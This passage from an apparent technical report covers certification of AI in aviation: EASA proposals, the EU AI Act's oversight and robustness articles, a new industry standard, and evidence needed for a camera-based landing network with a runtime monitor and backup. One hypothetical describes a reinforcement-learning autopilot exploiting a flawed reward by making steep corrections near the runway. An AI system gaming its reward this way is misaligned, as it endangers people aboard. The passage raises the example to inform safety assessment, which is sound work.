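EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a three-month consultation on the proposal, which covers only Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data.

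In comments to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA described the proposal as one framework for all aviation sectors. It classifies systems by their authority and also uses their safety impact to adjust the assurance requirements. Its subjects include technical robustness, human oversight and safety risk mitigation, so it is relevant to monitors, overrides and backups. The framework is generic, and it will have no direct link to the airworthiness rules for an airliner until a second proposal connects it to existing regulations.

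EASA had promised the second proposal for 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. The job is large because EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drones for amendment, along with all related certification specifications. In the presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows this phase of work running until 2027.

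On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A reinforcement-learning autopilot might practise landings in a simulator and earn points for touching down near the centreline. The training data has no labelled correct answers to check, so engineers have to examine the reward and the simulator. If the reward ignored bank angle, the model might learn to make steep corrections just above the runway.

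Proposed Issue 3 also covers Level 3, where the human is remote or absent. At Level 3A, the human can override only when safety requires it. Under the earlier assumptions, a pilot on board who receives an unexpected alert at 100 feet on the landing approach is about a second late. The radio link would delay a remote pilot further, and it could fail. The aircraft would therefore need to start the go-around by itself.

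### What the EU AI Act requires of aircraft

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, affects aircraft through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) when it adopts airworthiness rules for AI systems that are safety components. The manufacturer still deals with EASA, whose 2025 proposal is meant to translate those requirements into aviation terms.

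Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". An airliner on approach cannot halt safely, but the article applies its measures "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to adapt them to aviation. For the landing network, one control could disconnect the network and simultaneously start a go-around on independent guidance.

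Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, can provide that robustness, but the system must still have an appropriate level of accuracy.

In July 2026 The National Law Review reported that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The delay gives regulators more time to write detailed rules, but it does not relax the safety requirements for a current aircraft project, because those come from aviation law and any special conditions.

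### The industry standard and the US approach

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard for products that use AI, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to cover safety-related products in the aircraft and on the ground. The drafting committee has started with models that engineers train before approval and then freeze. The standard's planned life cycle runs from requirements and the operational design domain through data collection, training and testing to the code on board and its integration into the system.

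The new standard is designed to fill the gap between existing ones. ARP4754B and ARP4761A still cover safety assessment and architecture, and DO-178C still covers conventional software. An applicant would therefore develop the landing network under the new standard and its go-around logic under the existing ones. This division is practical, but the applicant still has to show at system level that the monitor catches the network's dangerous errors, because following the new standard would not show this by itself.

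The target date has slipped. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites the text as a draft in open consultation in 2025. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), EUROCAE's website still listed it as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. The helicopter project suggests that engineers can design to the draft, but they may have to redo work if the final text changes. Even after publication, each authority has to recognise the text before it becomes an accepted means of compliance there.

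The FAA's 2024 roadmap is less detailed than EASA's concept paper and has no numbered objectives for an applicant to work through, so a US applicant depends more on the issue papers for its own project. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. The FAA has also continued to fund research, such as the runway-alignment study by Paul and colleagues, which tests how a level A safety argument might look but does not commit the agency to accepting one.

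| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Use to an applicant now |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Objectives that a project can adopt by agreement |
| EASA's first rule proposal (2025-07) | Comments closed, responses pending | Shows the likely direction of the rules |
| EASA's second rule proposal | Promised for 2026, still awaited in September | None yet |
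| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Early guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, planned for 31 December 2026 | A working basis that may change |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | Explains the approach but gives no method of compliance |

### The traffic detector that might come first

The first approval may go to a system with a much easier safety problem. According to CAPA, Soudain said an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. CAPA's summary does not identify the manufacturer, but Daedalean's camera-based detector is the best-documented system that fits the description.

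No approval was widely reported in early 2026. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA described assistance to aircrew as an application that developers were exploring, and its list of recent AI work included no certified traffic detector. This is weak evidence of a delay because the list covers guidance and research, not individual certificates. The project may have been delayed, or EASA may have approved it with little publicity.

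A detector of this kind finds other aircraft in camera images and shows the pilot where they are. The pilot looks in that direction, decides whether the aircraft is a threat and manoeuvres if necessary. The network does not move the controls or choose the manoeuvre. The detector avoids the hardest problem in this field because switching it off returns the crew to an accepted way of flying.

It could still do harm if pilots searched less carefully because they trusted it. EASA lists over-reliance among the errors that AI may introduce, along with tasks that a person omits in the belief that the system is doing them. Suppose, for illustration, that an unaided pilot spots 60% of conflicting aircraft in time and the detector finds 50%, independently of the pilot. If the pilot keeps looking as before, the two together find 80%. If the pilot's own share falls to 20%, they find

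$$1 - (1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.2) = 60\%$$

and the detector has brought no benefit. If it found 90%, the total would be 92% even with the inattentive pilot. An assessor should therefore ask how pilots behave after months with the detector, as well as how many aircraft it finds. Continuous safety assessment can help answer that, provided the aircraft records missed traffic, which is difficult when neither the pilot nor the detector noticed it.

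Approval of the detector would set useful precedents for data, training records and in-service monitoring. It would provide little evidence about automatic switching close to the ground, because the detector does not require such switching.

### Can architecture replace assurance of the model?

Engineers disagree about how far a monitor and backup can make up for a lack of assurance in the network itself. Those who favor relying on architecture argue that nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, whereas engineers can prove properties of a simple monitor and backup. The switching rule for runtime assurance works for any command the network can issue, so ASTM F3269 lets the complex function remain unassured. Christensen and colleagues present their safety net, which stores a correction for every wrong answer, as a way to certify neural networks by design.

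That argument is strongest where there is a trusted answer or a dependable backup. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, so most of the safety case can rest on a monitor with an independent position source. The argument is weaker for the landing network, which has no complete table of right answers and whose backup can't be used once the aircraft is too low.

Some assurance of the model also makes the catastrophic target easier to meet. Without any evidence about the landing network, an assessor has to assume that it could make a dangerous error on every landing. At one landing every two hours, meeting the target would then require the monitor and backup to fail together on at most two landings in a billion. With evidence that the network makes a dangerous error at most once in 5,000 landings, they could fail together on up to one in 100,000 of those errors. Engineers also need to know how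 the network goes wrong so that they can test the monitor on realistic errors. A poor network would trigger so many go-arounds that the go-arounds themselves became a hazard.

Assurance of the model isn't sufficient on its own either. No practical amount of testing would show that a camera network by itself meets the target for catastrophic failures, and the ban on single failures exists because engineers can be wrong about any one component. EASA takes a middle position, letting architecture compensate for gaps in learning assurance but still requiring the safety assessment. It also mentions the more speculative idea of "licensing" an AI agent somewhat as authorities license pilots. But an examiner who watches a pilot land in a crosswind can infer a good deal about that pilot's other crosswind landings, whereas a network that handles one image correctly may fail on another that looks almost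 the same to a person.

The landing example needs both. The safety case can allow more uncertainty about the network when the backup is better, but the backup is weakest near the ground.

### An evidence list for the landing network

The list below is for a design in which the network guides the autopilot to a gate at 100 feet and may continue below it only while an independent source confirms the aircraft's position. Current EASA policy would probably exclude this design because of its assurance level, so the list describes what a manufacturer would prepare for a later approval. It is based on EASA's objectives and the calculations for the example.

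| Claim | Evidence | Question for the assessor to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The function and its limits are clear | A description of the operation, with a limit for each condition and the sensor that measures it | Which limits can the aircraft not measure in flight? |
| The hazard table is complete | Separate rows for lost, wrong and late outputs in each phase, with the safest action and the time left | What happens if the runway appears 300 metres too close? |
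| The data cover the domain | A map of well-covered and empty conditions, and labels checked against an independent survey | What does the aircraft do in a condition for which there are no pictures? |
| The network errs dangerously on at most one landing in 5,000 | At least 15,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error, in the mix of conditions expected in service | Did any test approach influence the training or the choice of model? |
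| The code on board matches the tested model | Comparisons on the flight processor, within an agreed error allowance | Have the compiler or processor changed since the comparison? |
| The monitor detects dangerous errors in time | Tests with every known type of error, measured false alarms, and a list of shared sensors, maps and labels | Which error would move all four runway corners together, and what would catch it? |
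| The backup can recover the aircraft | Flight tests and simulations of the go-around at the worst permitted weight, wind, bank and sink rate | Can the network put the aircraft into a state that nobody tested? |
| The pilot can correct errors that begin above 200 feet | Trials with ordinary crews who did not expect the failure | How many crews took part, and does the fault tree claim more than they showed? |
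| The remaining risk is acceptable | A fault tree that includes common causes and needless go-arounds | Which single event would mislead both the network and the monitor? |
| Attackers cannot easily corrupt the system | Controls on data, labels and software, with tests against altered pictures | Who could change a label without anyone noticing? |
| The function stays safe in service | Recorded approaches, agreed warning levels and a plan for retraining | What result would make the manufacturer withdraw the function, and who decides? |

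A strong answer in one row can't make up for a missing answer in another. For example, a million test approaches do not help if the survey that produced the labels was wrong. The assessor should follow a few dangerous errors through the whole table, from the hazard row to the monitor test, the backup's flight test and the fault tree. If the applicant lists a runway placed 300 metres too close as a hazard but never tests the monitor with that error, the safety case has a gap that reviewing each document separately might miss.

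The manufacturer can gather much of the evidence on the network's error rate before the network controls anything. It can run the network on airliners in service while crews land with existing equipment, and compare the network's position estimates with a more trustworthy source. A fleet that makes 5,000 landings a day would record 15,000 approaches in three days, but all of them would have similar seasonal sunlight and perhaps the same weather system. A full year would provide about 1.8 million approaches. If none contained a dangerous error, and the approaches were independent, the true rate would be below about one in 600,000 at 95% confidence. However, the best reference positions come from airports with a radio landing beam, and the network is most useful at airports without one. The manufacturer would still have to fly instrumented approaches at airports without a beam, or show that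 their runways and surroundings are similar enough for the results to apply.
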